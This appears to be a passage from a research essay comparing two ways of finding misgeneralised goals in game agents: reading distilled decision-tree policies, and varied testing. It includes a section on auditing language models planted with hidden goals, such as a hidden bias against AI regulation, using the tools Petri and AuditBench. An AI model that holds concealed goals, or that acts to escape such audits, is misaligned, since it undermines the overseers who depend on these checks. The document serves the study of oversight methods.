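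A similar experiment with game agents could use 30 agents with wrong goals and 30 sound ones. The experimenters would plant the wrong goals in several ways, perhaps by keeping the goal in one place during training, by always putting it beside the same object, or by training agents to imitate a faulty one. They would use modified games to confirm which agents were faulty, and keep the proportion secret from the testers. One group of testers would receive decision trees and another would receive videos. A third would receive neither but could build and run modified games. If every group had the same number of hours, the results would show whether reading the trees helps testers more than watching videos or running modified games. The experimenters would need to report results separately for trees that play the game themselves and trees distilled from networks.

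### Tasks too large for a small tree

Checking a policy by reading it requires a small tree that plays well. In the 2024 experiments by Kohler and colleagues, no program of up to 64 nodes matched the network in Tennis, which resembles Pong except that the player also moves towards and away from the net. Such programs also could not control Walker2d and Hopper, two simulated robots that walk and hop. The researchers improved the Tennis score by distilling a 32-node program for each side of the net and switching between them. This combination beat single programs of 32 and 64 nodes, but a reader would have to check both programs and the switching rule.

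The number of possible tests also grows much faster than the number of features. In Kohler and colleagues' 2025 study, the object list has 20 numbers for Pong, 180 for Seaquest and 452 for Breakout. If a tree can also test the difference between any two of these numbers, that adds 190 possible comparisons in Pong, 16,110 in Seaquest and 101,926 in Breakout. INTERPRETER ran out of memory on some games until it discarded the features that never change.

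The length of this list was the best predictor of how quickly a good small policy could compute its action. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, although the researchers set the passing score at 2,000 points, about a tenth of the human reference score. The largest task Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attempted has 17 numbers in its list, and they expect larger tasks to require shortening the list first.

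A tree can score as well as the network it came from and still act differently, so reading the tree may not be a reliable check if the network is the one that will play. In the Atari game Road Runner, one of Qian and Zhao's trees scored slightly better than its network, but the two chose the same action in only 54.7% of states.

This kind of check is even further from working for agents built on language models. Qian and Zhao suggest extending their method to such agents by treating the prompt as the observation and each piece of output text as an action. But a prompt can contain references to almost anything, so there is no short list of objects to start from. Nobody appears to have produced a small tree that could stand in for such an agent.

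Auditors of language models therefore rely on the models' behaviour and on partial views of their internal activity. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, expands short instructions into long conversations that probe a model, then scores the transcripts for concerning or bizarre behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on every target with 106 instructions and gave their auditor the 50 highest-scoring transcripts. The auditor found some behaviours it had usually missed, but its overall success rate was 30.9%, compared with 35.5% without Petri. In runs where it read summaries of the transcripts, it questioned the target only about a third as often as without Petri, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri. A decision tree could similarly distract a tester by drawing attention to its own cues and away from everything else.

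### Reading compared with varied testing

The main argument for reading policies is that it narrows the search for faults. In Seaquest, a tester who suspected that any pair of changing features might be misleadingly correlated would have to build 1,431 modified games. Someone who had read the INTERPRETER program could start with at most 14, one for each comparison in the program. Reading can also reveal faults that random testing could easily miss because they are on branches the agent almost never uses, such as the step into lava in DistShift.

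Lopez-Miguel and colleagues show that a program can do some of this without a human reader. It takes a rule from one part of the state space, mirrors it into the symmetrical part, and makes the agent follow the mirrored rule there. If the return goes up, the original policy was weak in that region. For Half Cheetah, 14% of attempts found an improvement, and the largest was 2.9%. But because the method measures improvement by the original reward in the original task, it finds gaps in skill and would miss a shortcut that doesn't lower the return in training.

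The argument against using policy reading as a check is that varied testing may find the same faults without a readable policy. In CoinRun, for example, the experimenters found the fault just by moving the coin. Brown and Young tested each of their agents in more than 250 new environments without reading any policies. During training, the minimax-regret method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues searches for levels that expose a wrong goal.

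Language models could make such testing easier. In *RevengeBench* (2026), twelve models tried to reconstruct 75 hidden game policies as code by watching each policy play, forming hypotheses, and writing their own players to probe it. Their reconstructions differed from the hidden policies in behavior by 34% to 72% less than a random policy did. This is impressive without access to the original code, but the remaining difference could easily include a rule that matters only in rare states.

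AuditBench also gives some support to testing. On one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, and two tools that generate varied prompts each raised it to 15. But the comparison may underestimate what reading could do for a small game agent, because a sparse autoencoder gives only a partial and noisy view of a network, while a decision tree that plays the game is the whole policy.

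Varied testing can only reveal a dependence on something that the tests vary. If the coin is always at the end of the level, testing an agent on more CoinRun levels will not show that it just runs right. But a person reading its policy could notice that no rule mentions the coin, if the policy's vocabulary included the coin.

Nobody has yet had one group read the policies and another test the same agents for an equal time, then counted the faults each group found. A developer can already use a readable policy to decide which modified games to build first, but should also run some that they would not have chosen from reading it. A tree that looks free of faults is not a good enough reason to skip those tests, because nobody has measured how often reading a policy reveals its faults.
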